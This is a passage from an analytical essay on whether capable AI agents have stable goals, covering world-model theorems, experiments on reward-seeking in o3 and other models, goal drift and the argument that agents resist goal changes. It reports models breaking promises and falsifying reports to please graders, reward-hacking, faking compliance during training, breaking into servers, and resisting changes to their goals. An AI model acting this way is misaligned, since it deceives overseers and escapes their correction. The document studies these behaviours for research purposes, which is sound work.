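Companies are a harder case because they can spend years on one product. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that companies achieve long-run goals although the parts doing the work may not want them. In the discussion of *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, another commenter observed that employees' incentives often conflict, and conflict more as a company grows and adds levels of management. A warehouse worker may care only about wages, but contracts, budgets and managers have to keep directing the work towards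 the same product until it is ready. If the board chose a different product every week, the company would never finish one.

### Habits and goals that depend on the situation

A laboratory technician can measure reaction rates by following a chemist's written instructions, without knowing or caring what the rates are for. His actions are coherent because the chemist chose them to serve her purpose. If the thermometer breaks and the instructions don't cover it, he has to stop or work out for himself what would serve that purpose. Habits also let people act coherently without thinking about the goal, but they store the results of earlier learning, which may not fit a new problem.

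In their dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, the AI researchers Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott discuss how far habits can replace planning. "Consequentialism" here means choosing actions for their results. They compare an AI that works towards a fixed goal in every situation with one that can pursue goals well but whose own goal, if it has one at all, depends on the situation. MacDermott thinks high capability requires only the second kind, while Gillen thinks such an AI would be unstable once it reflected on its goals.

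They agree that an AI able to carry out a six-month research project would have to identify an objective, break it into parts, test its ideas and revise its plans. MacDermott imagines a machine that does all this using only the computers assigned to it. It might understand how to break into a server and take over more processors, yet never see a reason to. It would have learned its strategies from human researchers and would mostly combine them in new ways. He adds that a system needn't be equally goal-directed in everything it does. It might look ahead to choose its chess moves but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard.

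Gillen replies that original research keeps producing problems that stored habits cannot solve. To solve them, an AI has to learn general routines, such as noticing that it lacks some knowledge and finding a way to get it. He claims that in any novel six-month project, he could find more than ten parts that are less like the AI's training data than the steps for getting extra processors are. An AI that could handle those parts would probably apply the same routines to its shortage of computing power.

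MacDermott had no refutation but wasn't convinced, because whether a system can use a piece of knowledge depends on how it learned it. Some language models can name an actor's mother but can't name her son when given only her name. A routine for finding useful knowledge might similarly miss some of what the system knows.

MacDermott and Gillen also disagree about whether a trained habit would survive a long project. Suppose developers train an AI to favour one style of research. MacDermott expects this to change which ideas the AI considers without giving it a new goal. Gillen thinks that after six months the AI might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas, and would then practise having them. Gillen's prediction is plausible if the AI examines its own methods, as research often requires. A commenter on the dialogue hoped developers could prevent the AI from reflecting on the highest-level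 questions while still allowing more ordinary reflection. Gillen doubted this would work, because the restriction would have to hold for months while making the problem harder to solve.

Habits may also turn into goals over time. In *ricraz's shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a spectrum from rules of thumb to agents. For example, ordinary moral concerns, such as caring about other people's welfare, can combine into something like a committed utilitarian within the same person.

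The argument for a lasting link requires a goal to guide the agent in every situation that is part of pursuing it, but not in all situations. A long research project, for example, involves reading, writing code, asking for money and dealing with failed experiments. If the goal of finishing has no influence on the agent in one of these situations, the project will stall there. But the goal can be absent while the agent is telling jokes, and it can disappear when the project ends.

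### Changing goals between projects

When the chemist takes up the cello, she begins a project that needs years of practice in a sensible order. She has to keep at it, and her actions have to follow from her new goal. If her link from goal to action had worked only for chemistry, she would want to play but be unable to act on that desire. An agent that reliably achieves large and particular results under one goal after another therefore needs link stability, as well as commitment for the length of each project.

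The argument doesn't show that such an agent needs goal stability. The walker that picks a new direction every 100 steps completes every 100-step journey it begins, and it wouldn't complete any more of them by keeping one direction forever. The conclusion that capable agents have permanent goals needs a further premise, such as that coherent agents resist changes to their goals.

An agent with changing goals may succeed at every project and still have little lasting effect. If the walker goes 100 steps to the right and then 100 to the left, it completes both journeys and ends up where it started. Benson-Tilsen asks what determines a mind's final effects and warns that any reversible effect might later be reversed. An agent with changing goals can still have large lasting effects if its later goals don't conflict with its earlier ones, or if its work is hard to undo. The cellist, for example,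 can sell her laboratory equipment but can't easily unpublish her results.

Keeping one goal forever would prevent this, but Benson-Tilsen mentions other things that might determine a mind's final effects. The mind might hold to a virtue, decide by something like parliamentary debate, or keep passing control from one centre to another. He also allows that some minds have no small part that determines their final effects.

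Link stability also does not require the same machinery under every goal. An agent could build a new link each time its goal changed. But it would need some way to build the link correctly, and an agent that had just lost its means of turning goals into actions would struggle to do that.

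## One mechanism that can serve many goals

An agent whose goals change doesn't have to build a new link from goal to action each time. A satnav uses the same maps and the same method of finding a route whether the driver enters the dentist's address or the airport's. Such a system has link stability without goal stability, but it is less clear how far minds can work this way.

### Goals as inputs

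Computer scientists call such a mechanism a goal-conditioned policy. Unlike an ordinary policy, it assigns an action to every combination of situation and goal:

*aₜ* = *π*(*hₜ*, *ψ*)

Here *hₜ* is the history of the agent's observations and actions up to time *t*, and *ψ* is its current goal. The goal takes the place of the utilities in the earlier definition of the link. Beliefs are not a separate input, so the policy has to derive them from the history and from what it learned in training.

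*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes a toy world small enough that we can trace a single decision. It has five squares in a row, numbered −2 to 2, and the agent can press left or right. A press either moves the agent one square or fails and leaves it where it is. At either end, pressing outwards takes it back to the middle. Suppose left works 90 per cent of the time and right works 60 per cent.

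The agent is on square 1, and its goal is to be on square 0 after its next move. Moving left gets it there with probability 0.9 and moving right never does, so the policy outputs left. Now someone replaces the goal with being on square 2 after the next move. The agent's square, history and policy are the same, but moving right achieves the new goal with probability 0.6 and moving left never does, so the policy outputs right.

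A longer goal uses more of the agent's knowledge. Suppose the agent starts in the middle and has to reach either end, then return to the middle on the next move. It can take any amount of time to reach an end, so only the last press affects its chance of success. That press works with probability 0.9 at the left end and 0.6 at the right end, so a good agent heads left. Anyone who saw the agent head left and knew it was perfect at such tasks could infer that the press is at least as reliable at the left end as at the right.

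### What a flexible agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) formalized this kind of inference in *General agents contain world models*, proving that any agent able to meet a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. By a "world model" they mean an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the current state and the agent's action. Other researchers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things they call world models.

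The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes. The agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, each of which it must meet immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

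Richens and colleagues define competence by a regret bound, which limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − *δ*) × P(best possible policy succeeds)

If *δ* is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. This has to hold for every goal up to depth *n*, but it doesn't matter how the agent works or how it learned. Someone who sets such an agent various goals and watches its choices can then estimate any transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

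√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ].

For *P* = 0.6 and *δ* = 0.1, the error falls to about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. An agent that can handle more complicated goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two opposite bets. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often pressing right works from the middle square. She puts the agent on square 1 and gives it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press left first, and then right must work at most *r* times in ten tries from the middle. Or it can press right first, and then right must work more than *r* times in the ten tries. The agent can't affect how often the presses work, so it should choose the likelier alternative, and its first press reveals its choice.

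When *r* is 5, right will work more than five times with probability 0.63, so the agent presses right. When *r* is 6, right will work at most six times with probability 0.62, so the agent presses left. The switch at 6 indicates that right works about six times in ten. An agent that only had to do half as well as the best possible policy might switch at 5 or 7, but the researcher could get a closer estimate by asking for more tries. She can recover the whole model by repeating this for every square and action.

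Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next move without containing a world model. For example, an agent on square 1 that wants to be on square 2 should press right whether right works 60 per cent of the time or 5 per cent, so it doesn't need to know how often right works.

A further experiment tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violated the regret bound, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered models still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents mastered goals of greater depth *n*.

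Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as *δ* is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin and still do at least half as well as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, including agents to which every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals refer to the actual states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it wouldn't need to know the underlying world. The theorem might also fail if delay were penalized, since after its first press the agent can meet these goals by wandering at random for as long as it takes.

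The theorem supports the idea that an agent can keep something useful when its goal changes, because how often a press works matters under every goal. But it doesn't show that the agent has a single mechanism for all its goals. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

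The fixed set of states is a more serious limit for the dispute about open-ended agents, because every goal in the theorem is a combination of states and actions that exist from the start. At age ten, the chemist couldn't have accepted the goal of measuring a reaction rate, however well she planned. An agent that forms new concepts and uses them to form new goals needs more than a policy that works for every goal on a fixed list.

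### Changing the goal during a task

DeepMind researchers had already tested what happens when someone changes an agent's goal partway through an episode. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in simulated three-dimensional worlds with ramps and coloured objects. A typical goal was to hold a purple sphere or to see another player. At every step, the agent's neural network received the agent's first-person view and its current goal. An episode lasted 900 steps, or about two minutes, and during training the goal never changed within an episode.

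For the test, they chose 500 tasks with simple goals and lengthened each episode by half. The agent pursued one goal for the first third, which didn't count towards its score. They then gave it a different goal and scored it over the remaining 900 steps. Any other players did nothing. For comparison, they repeated the test but reset the agent's internal state, which holds its memory, when the goal changed, so that it effectively started afresh. They also tested an agent that acted at random.

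The agent scored almost exactly the same with its memory as without it, so the old goal did no measurable harm. Oddly, the minute it had already spent in the same world didn't help either. The agent may have remembered little of use, or its knowledge of the layout may have helped about as much as traces of the old goal hurt, and we can't tell which from the scores.

The experiment is good evidence of link stability for simple goals that someone else supplies. It doesn't test commitment, because the agent had no long project to abandon and received its goal again at every step. The agent also didn't choose its own goals. Only the training process was open-ended, because it kept producing new tasks as the agents improved.

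Stooke and colleagues also describe a change of plan that an observer could mistake for a change of goal. An agent could achieve its goal in any of three ways, one of which was to put a black pyramid on an orange floor. It set out to do this, then saw a yellow sphere and put the pyramid beside that instead, which also met the goal. The agent had found a better way to achieve the same goal.

Researchers have since built agents that accept a wider range of goals. Richens and colleagues mention several that can follow new instructions written in temporal logic, a formal language for specifying what should happen and in what order. Language models now take goals as ordinary text, although the goals they pursue can drift during a long task.

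### Goal-completeness

Shapira calls an AI "goal-complete" if it can accept any goal as an input and then effectively steer the future towards it. He modelled the term on "Turing-complete", which describes a machine that can run any program if it has enough time and memory. The 1976 arcade game Breakout had its own purpose-built circuits, whereas today's games, microwave ovens and electric toothbrushes all use general-purpose chips running different programs. Shapira expects AI to develop in the same way, with general systems for achieving goals replacing narrow ones.

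A critic objected that the no-free-lunch theorems make goal-completeness impossible. These theorems are about methods of searching a finite set of options for the best one. No method does better than blind search when results are averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options. The critic concluded that no system can be better than any other at achieving goals in general.

But the theorems assume that the searcher discovers an option's value only by trying it, whereas a goal-complete agent knows its goal from the start. Suppose a cart can go left or right, and a goal labels each destination good or bad, so there are four possible goals. A cart that doesn't know the goal succeeds on two of the four, whichever way it goes. A cart that knows the goal and where each direction leads succeeds on three, failing only when both destinations are bad.

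The critic's argument is stronger for very detailed goals. Most conceivable goals would specify something like the exact position of every atom in the universe. A superintelligence and a monkey would both fail at nearly all of these, so their average scores would hardly differ. This is true but matters little, because people and machines actually pursue a small, structured class of goals. These concern things like bridges and reaction rates, and methods that work for one often help with another. Shapira similarly argued that it is useful to call computers universal, even though most possible outputs are immensely long strings of nearly random digits that no real computer could produce.

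The word "effectively" causes more difficulty. A machine that tried random actions forever would eventually achieve many goals, and Shapira accepts that this is a degenerate case of goal-completeness. Goal-completeness must therefore come in degrees, depending on how many kinds of goal an agent can achieve, how reliably and how quickly. In the world-model theorem, *δ* measures reliability and *n* measures complexity, but nothing measures speed, so random wandering can do very well there.

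Shapira's prediction is plausible for tasks that keep changing, but engineers may still prefer a narrow system for a job where they need to test every response. His analogy also depends on an AI separating its goal from its other workings, as a computer separates a program from the chip that runs it. Engineers designed computers that way, but nobody decides where in a neural network a learned goal should go, so training may not produce a similar separation.

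### Whether goals and machinery come apart

The philosopher Carlsmith describes an agent with a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes the agent's world model, reasoning and skills. Changing the goal in the slot redirects the whole engine. He thinks it is an open question whether advanced AI systems will have this structure. Their behaviour might instead come from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that different circumstances trigger, with no clear line between their goals and their abilities.

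Carlsmith thinks this is a matter of degree and puts humans somewhere in the middle. If you describe an unfamiliar task to someone, they will often do it decently on the first attempt. But the same person may not want a biscuit until they walk past the jar. Experience also produces rules of thumb that suit only some goals. A bond trader who relies on instinct may do better than one who reasons through every trade, but the same instincts could lose money when trading cryptocurrency.

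In another of Carlsmith's examples, Bob and Fred, who are equally intelligent and fit, apply for work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will distract him and make him gentler when he pushes animals into cages. Carlsmith acknowledges that many people, including spies in governments they despise, work well for ulterior reasons.

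An agent may also be worse at pursuing a new goal because it lacks the skills. When the chemist takes up the cello, she can plan at once, so she finds a teacher, books lessons and practises scales. Her skill at spotting colour changes in a flask doesn't help her play, and her fingers will need years of training. But she is already doing what best serves her new goal with the abilities she has, so her link from goal to action is working. Bob, by contrast, has the strength to do the job, but his compassion interferes with his plan. If traces of an old goal interfered with a new one in the same way, the link itself would be weaker.

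Stooke and colleagues' agent comes close to having a goal slot, because its designers gave it a separate component for processing the goal. In that component's activity, they found details of the goal, such as how many ways there were to achieve it. They found information about whether the agent was holding an object only elsewhere in the network. But the goal also had effects outside its own component. The agent kept track of facts that mattered to the option it was pursuing, but not of all the facts that mattered to the other options. Changing its goal would therefore also change what it kept track of.

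Goertzel, whose OpenCog can revise its own reward function, thinks goals and machinery are more closely connected than this. In his view, thinking about how to get a reward can even change what counts as a single action. The cellist might begin by wanting to play the right notes. As practice trains her ear, her goal changes too, because she starts to care about differences in tone that she couldn't hear before.

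Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, defines a formal agent that receives goals as inputs, and he measures its intelligence by its average success across goals and environments. But he argues against understanding or building real general intelligences as maximisers of a single utility function. An AGI would have to interpret goals such as growth or human safety in particular situations, and it might rewrite the part of its code that contains them. He concludes that formal objectives are meaningful only when considered together with the situations the system encounters.

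One of Goertzel's own designs is nevertheless fairly modular. GOLEM, a plan for an AI that improves itself, has a Goal Evaluator that scores possible futures and a separate Predictor that estimates how likely a given program is to bring them about. One version keeps the Goal Evaluator fixed, while another lets experience change every component. Goertzel thinks the fixed version would be easier to prove safe but the adaptive one would learn better. The design fits his concession that people could in principle attach any goal to an intelligent system.

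Goertzel also observes that mammals tend to be both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, which he takes as evidence that intelligence and values are intertwined. This is weak evidence against separability. Mammals also spend more effort raising their young, which might explain the compassion. Even if intelligent animals tend to have certain values, it doesn't follow that changing an animal's values would make it less intelligent.

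Goertzel is right that a goal depends on the machinery that interprets it. An instruction to stand near a purple sphere is useless to an agent that can't recognise spheres. So people can replace an agent's goal only with one it can interpret. With a mind like the cellist's, they may have to test the link from goal to action by changing her beliefs instead of her goal. If she cares about her tone, and her teacher shows her that a different fingering would improve it, she should change her fingering.

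## What trained AI agents show about fixed and changing goals

An AI system that learns from rewards may acquire goals beyond those people give it, because training strengthens whatever led to a high score. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran experiments on language models that bear on whether training produces one fixed goal and whether models keep to the goals people give them. Nostalgebraist and another forum writer, Ruthenis, had already disagreed about what to expect.

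### Whether training favours a fixed goal

Nostalgebraist sees no reason to expect training to produce an agent with a fixed goal. Most trained AI models, like humans, don't seem to have one. AlphaGo comes closer, because its search procedure directs the neural network and looks only for winning moves. But the network also plays well without the search. Nostalgebraist thinks general abilities are tools that can serve one goal after another, without a permanent goal directing them.

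Ruthenis agrees that humans aren't fixed-goal agents but argues that training pushes AI systems in that direction:

1. Training repeatedly adjusts an agent so that it scores better on some measure, R.
2. In a narrow setting, habits are enough for a high score. A calculator doesn't need goals to do arithmetic.
3. In a varied enough setting, the agent keeps meeting situations that its habits don't cover, and it hasn't enough memory to store a habit for each. It needs a process that creates new habits as it goes along.
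4. Training corrects this process whenever the new habits fail to serve R.
5. So training pushes the agent towards having a process that always re-aims it at R.

Ruthenis adds that any other goal would sometimes distract the agent and lower its score, so it would eventually pursue R alone. But Ruthenis doesn't expect real training to get that far. It may stop partway, as evolution did with humans, and the agent's goal may only approximate R. If developers train an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the same corner, the agent may just learn to go to that corner. With more varied mazes, Ruthenis expects it to learn to look for cheese, even in a strangely shaped maze with an unfamiliar kind of cheese.

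Most of the criticism under the post concerned step 4. One commenter pointed out that an agent could want something other than R, realise that it had to score well on R to get through training, and do so until it no longer needed to. During training, this agent would be indistinguishable from one that wanted R. Ruthenis replied that such an agent would in effect be pursuing R, and that more varied training would leave fewer situations in which it stopped. The commenter answered that its loyalty to R would still be superficial, and that no training could cover every situation a clever agent might get into.

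The same commenter distinguished knowing about R from caring about it. Each new training task may teach the agent more about what earns points without changing what it wants. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but it gave them a general ability to plan, which they use for many other purposes. Ruthenis thought that training would have time to re-aim an AI before it could escape, just as humans spent most of their history as hunter-gatherers, fully exposed to natural selection. This example seems to support the commenter's view, since all that time didn't make human planning serve reproduction.

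The commenter also doubted that the process in step 3 has to be in charge. An agent could have a habit of stopping to think whenever it is somewhere unfamiliar, then store the result as a new habit and carry on. A further objection was that an agent could work out how to win a particular game of Go without a representation of R. Another was that if a set of habits got full marks on every training task, training would have nothing to correct. Ruthenis answers that no set of habits could get full marks on every task if the tasks were varied enough.

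Step 3 is convincing. An agent that has to cope with new situations needs a general way to work out what would serve its goal, which is close to needing link stability. But this leads to goal stability only if R rewards the same thing everywhere. People train language models on tasks with different instructions, so a model can score well by adopting whatever goal the current instructions set. Ruthenis describes people in a similar way. Each time they work on a problem, they reason much as a fixed-goal agent would, then switch to another target, so they have commitment without goal stability.

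These tasks vary, but something scores the result in each one. If varied training favours a goal that is useful everywhere, getting a good score is an obvious candidate.

### Reward-seeking and reward-hacking

A grader is whatever scores a model's attempts. It might be a set of tests that a program has to pass, or another AI model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

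People often confuse reward-seeking with reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates the two with examples. An AI-controlled boat in a well-known racing game hacked its reward by repeatedly spinning round to collect points, but it had no concept of a grader. A coding model might notice that it could cheat on the tests but do the work properly because it reasoned that a grader would probably catch it, which would be seeking reward without hacking. If it cheated because it decided that the grader wouldn't notice, it would be doing both.

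The boat resembles the tic-tac-toe player with a table of moves, because it repeats what worked before. A reward-seeker is more like the minimax player, since it changes what it does if it learns that the grader rewards something different.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is to please the grader behaves like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed. They avoided putting the grader's preferences in the model's instructions because capable models may recognise this as a test. In one trial that did put them there, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

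They therefore trained the models further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and research papers. One collection described a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership insists on double ones. Another reversed the two preferences. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, not how AI models respond, so a model had no behaviour to copy. Both styles work equally well and any competent model can use either, so a lack of skill couldn't explain a difference in behaviour. They repeated this with two other choices of coding style.

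Setting two authorities against each other solved a problem from earlier trials, in which the documents described only one. In those trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. It seemed to care about European law if judged only by its behaviour.

For each pair of authorities, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model with opposite beliefs and calculated

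Δ = logit *R*₁ − logit *R*₂.

Here *R*₁ is how often a model uses a style when it believes the grader wants that style and the other authority wants the alternative. *R*₂ is how often it uses the same style when it believes the reverse. The logit of a rate *R* is log(*R*/(1 − *R*)), which lets researchers compare changes in common behaviours with changes in rare ones. If Δ is positive, the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

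They checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. The method nearly always identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training rather than the method, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. That is plausible, but the method still hasn't been shown to recognise loyalty to users as reliably as loyalty to graders.

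### What changed as OpenAI trained o3

Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, Δ rose during training whenever the grader was one of the two authorities. It stayed small and changed little when the choice was between users, the leadership and European law.

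They also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing the job. A model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. The last column applies the formula for Δ to these rates.

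| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one hand-picked transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership regarded any broken promise as a serious failure. It then reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, so it made the promise and broke it. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report, the late version also responded much more strongly than the early one.

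The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewarded finishing. Most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. This fits the idea that the late version already assumed graders rewarded only finishing the job, but doesn't prove it.

These results are evidence of a working goal-to-action link, because the late version changed its behaviour to suit its new beliefs about how to please the grader. They also suggest that training changed what the model pursued. Alternatively, later versions may just be better at absorbing or recalling documents. The comparisons without the grader don't fully rule this out, because a model that isn't trying to please users or comply with European law will have a small Δ however well it remembers what each requires. But Højmark and colleagues separately examined recall,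 the length of the model's reasoning and other possible causes, and found that none adequately explained the rise in Δ.

Δ clearly rose on short programming problems and in the promise test, but the evidence was mixed on moral dilemmas and realistic programming exercises. Models sometimes failed to recall the documents during a task, so a small Δ could mean either that a model had no goal tied to the grader or that it had such a goal but didn't use the new belief it needed to act on it.

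Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. The original gpt-oss-120b's choice between two ways of building a list shifted by an average of 33 percentage points depending on which one it believed the grader preferred. In the version trained to cheat, the shift was 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 points to 15. Cheating on tests has nothing to do with how to build a list, so the training had affected more than the behaviour it rewarded, though the size of this effect varied greatly between models.

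### Whether a reward-seeker has a fixed goal

Like novelty search, a model that always tries to please its grader has one abstract aim but changing targets, such as single quotation marks in one task and an honest report in the next. If training produces such models, Ruthenis was right that training can favour an aim that applies across many tasks. But Ruthenis expected the cheese-finding agent to want cheese, not the reward for finding it. The critics were right that an agent can score well in training while wanting something its designers did not intend.

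The o3 results don't show that the model is a fixed-goal agent, with a single aim directing everything it does. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular kinds of situations. A model might try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation and think about graders only in tasks like those it met in training. Their method also doesn't reveal whether pleasing the grader is a final goal or a means to one, such as avoiding further changes by its developers. If it were a means, the model would stop pleasing graders once they had no power over it, while its final goal stayed the same.

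Reward-seeking may also be difficult to train away. If developers reward honesty, a reward-seeker will act honestly wherever it expects a grader to check, so training will have nothing left to correct. Højmark and colleagues mention earlier work in which training against deceptive behaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. That kind of failure could occur if training changed the model's beliefs about what earns a reward without changing its goal.

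Newer models show signs of the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differs between tasks that are easier and harder to cheat on. When researchers interfered with the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward during training. This is stronger evidence than a model's written reasoning, because a model can write about graders without acting on what it writes, or take them into account without mentioning them. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader it hadn't mentioned.

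Meinke, who worked on the o3 experiments, thinks that models now generally become reward-seekers. Meinke cites an incident in which models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training had presumably never rewarded them for that, so habit alone wouldn't explain it. But a model determined to complete its task might do the same without thinking about a grader. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know what the models would have done if they had believed the grader disapproved.

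Reward-seeking may not be as general as Meinke suggests. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Perhaps Olmo's training didn't make it a reward-seeker, or perhaps the invented documents didn't change its beliefs enough to affect its behaviour. Either way, a result from one training run of o3 doesn't show what reinforcement learning does to language models in general.

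### Why varied training might produce reward-seeking

One possible explanation for the difference is that the models learned from different ranges of tasks. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, explores this idea with a deliberately simple mathematical model. *Physics of RL* sorts attempts at a task into those in which the AI reasons about its reward and those in which it relies on habits suited to the task. Both approaches improve with use. Let *p* be the probability that the AI reasons about reward, *s* its success rate when it does and *h* its success rate when it relies on habit. In its simplest form, this kind of model has *p* change over time as

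d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *h*).

Biologists use equations like this to model how an advantageous trait spreads. Suppose *p* starts at 1 in 1,000 and reasoning about reward succeeds 10 percentage points more often than habit. With a single kind of task, *p* would take about 69 units of time to reach one half. If habits become equally successful after 20 units, reasoning about reward loses its advantage while *p* is still below 1 per cent.

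Now suppose there are 91 kinds of task, and a tenth of any change in *p* on one of them carries over to each of the others. Then *p* grows ten times as fast and reaches one half after about 7 units. If the AI has to learn its habits separately for each kind of task, those habits won't catch up in time. With more kinds of task, reasoning about reward can start out rarer and still take over.

This result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward has an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as habits do. One commenter on the post objected that a reward-seeker may need the same practical skills as any other agent. An agent can know that the grader wants a sound bridge without knowing how to design one, so learning to think about the grader might add work for little benefit. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many tasks but isn't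 a form of reward-seeking. Varied training should favour many general skills, including understanding and carrying out instructions.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and training methods. Such measurements could help test whether more varied training does favour reward-seeking, as *Physics of RL* suggests. If it does, that would give some support to Ruthenis's claim that variety pushes agents towards a general aim, but it wouldn't imply that the aim is permanent, because a model that learned to please graders through one kind of training might learn a different goal through another.

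### Keeping to a goal during a long task

The reward-seeking experiments compare models at different stages of training. Whether an agent keeps to its assigned goal during a task is a separate question. Developers usually give a language model its goal in ordinary words at the start of a task. As the model works, its context window (the text it can take into account) fills with a record of what it has done and read. Stooke and colleagues' agents received their goal again at every step, whereas a language model may have to act on an instruction from hundreds of pages earlier.

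*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied goal drift, the tendency of an agent to depart over time from the goal in its instructions. The agents learned nothing permanent during the tests, so any drift came from the situation and the growing text. In some tests, other goals in the environment competed with the assigned one. In others, the agent first had to pursue a different goal as a means to an end. The researchers then measured how far the agent's choices departed from a neutral baseline.

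All the agents drifted more from their goals when they had to adapt over a long period and when they were deliberately pressured to do something else. Agents of different ability also differed greatly in how well they kept to their goals. Further experiments suggested that part of the cause was that the agents became more likely to continue patterns in the text as the context window filled up.

Such drift needn't mean that an agent's goal has changed. Suppose an agent has to cut a company's emissions but first needs to raise money, so it makes fifty profitable trades. It now has enough money, yet it makes a fifty-first trade. It may have come to value profit for its own sake, as Wang's theory of goal alienation would predict. It may just be repeating what it did before. Or it may have miscalculated and believe it still needs more money.

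Only the first of these is a loss of commitment to the original goal. In the second, the link from goal to action has weakened, and in the third, the goal and the link are intact but the agent has a false belief. Researchers could distinguish the three by changing the circumstances. If trading became unprofitable, an agent that wanted profit would look for another way to make money, while one that was repeating a pattern would keep trading. If the agent turned to cutting emissions after someone showed it its bank balance, it had kept its original goal. Since Arike and colleagues found evidence of pattern-matching, at least some of the drift they measured probably came from a weakened link.

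Comparing an agent with a baseline helps to rule out incompetence, because an agent that was always bad at the job would do badly in both conditions. But an agent may also become less competent as its context grows. Suppose it spends 90 per cent of its budget on the assigned goal at the start, 80 per cent after a long but uneventful period, and 60 per cent after an equally long period with a competing goal. Only the 20-point difference between the two long periods would be due to the competing goal, and the initial 10-point drop might come from trouble handling so much text.

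*Inherited Goal Drift: Contextual Pressure Can Undermine Agentic Goals* (2026) followed up this research, and as its title indicates, contextual pressure can still undermine an agent's goals. It also refers to Vending-Bench, a test by Backlund and Petersson in which a language model manages a simulated vending machine. Even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that such models process. Such a failure needn't involve a competing goal. For example, a manager who wrongly believes a delivery has arrived may stop ordering stock while still wanting the business to do well.

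Goal drift tests also measure drift from the goal that someone assigned, which may not be the goal that explains the agent's behaviour. Suppose a model is given one goal at the start of a task, then switches to another after a message halfway through urges it to. It has drifted from its assigned goal. But if training taught it to follow the most recent message, its underlying aim hasn't changed, and its actions followed from that aim before and after the switch.

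## Whether a coherent agent would resist changes to its goals

An agent that foresaw its goals drifting might try to prevent it. If a working link from goal to action gives the agent a reason to try, then agents with a stable link will also tend to have stable goals, and capable agents might settle on fixed goals even if nobody designed them to.

### Judging a change by the present goal

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would protect their goals, and Bostrom lists "goal-content integrity" among his convergent instrumental goals. The argument runs as follows:

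1. An agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. The agent will do more for that goal in the future if it still has it then.
3. It judges every option, including a change of goal, by the goal it has now.
4. So it has a reason to prevent its final goal from changing.

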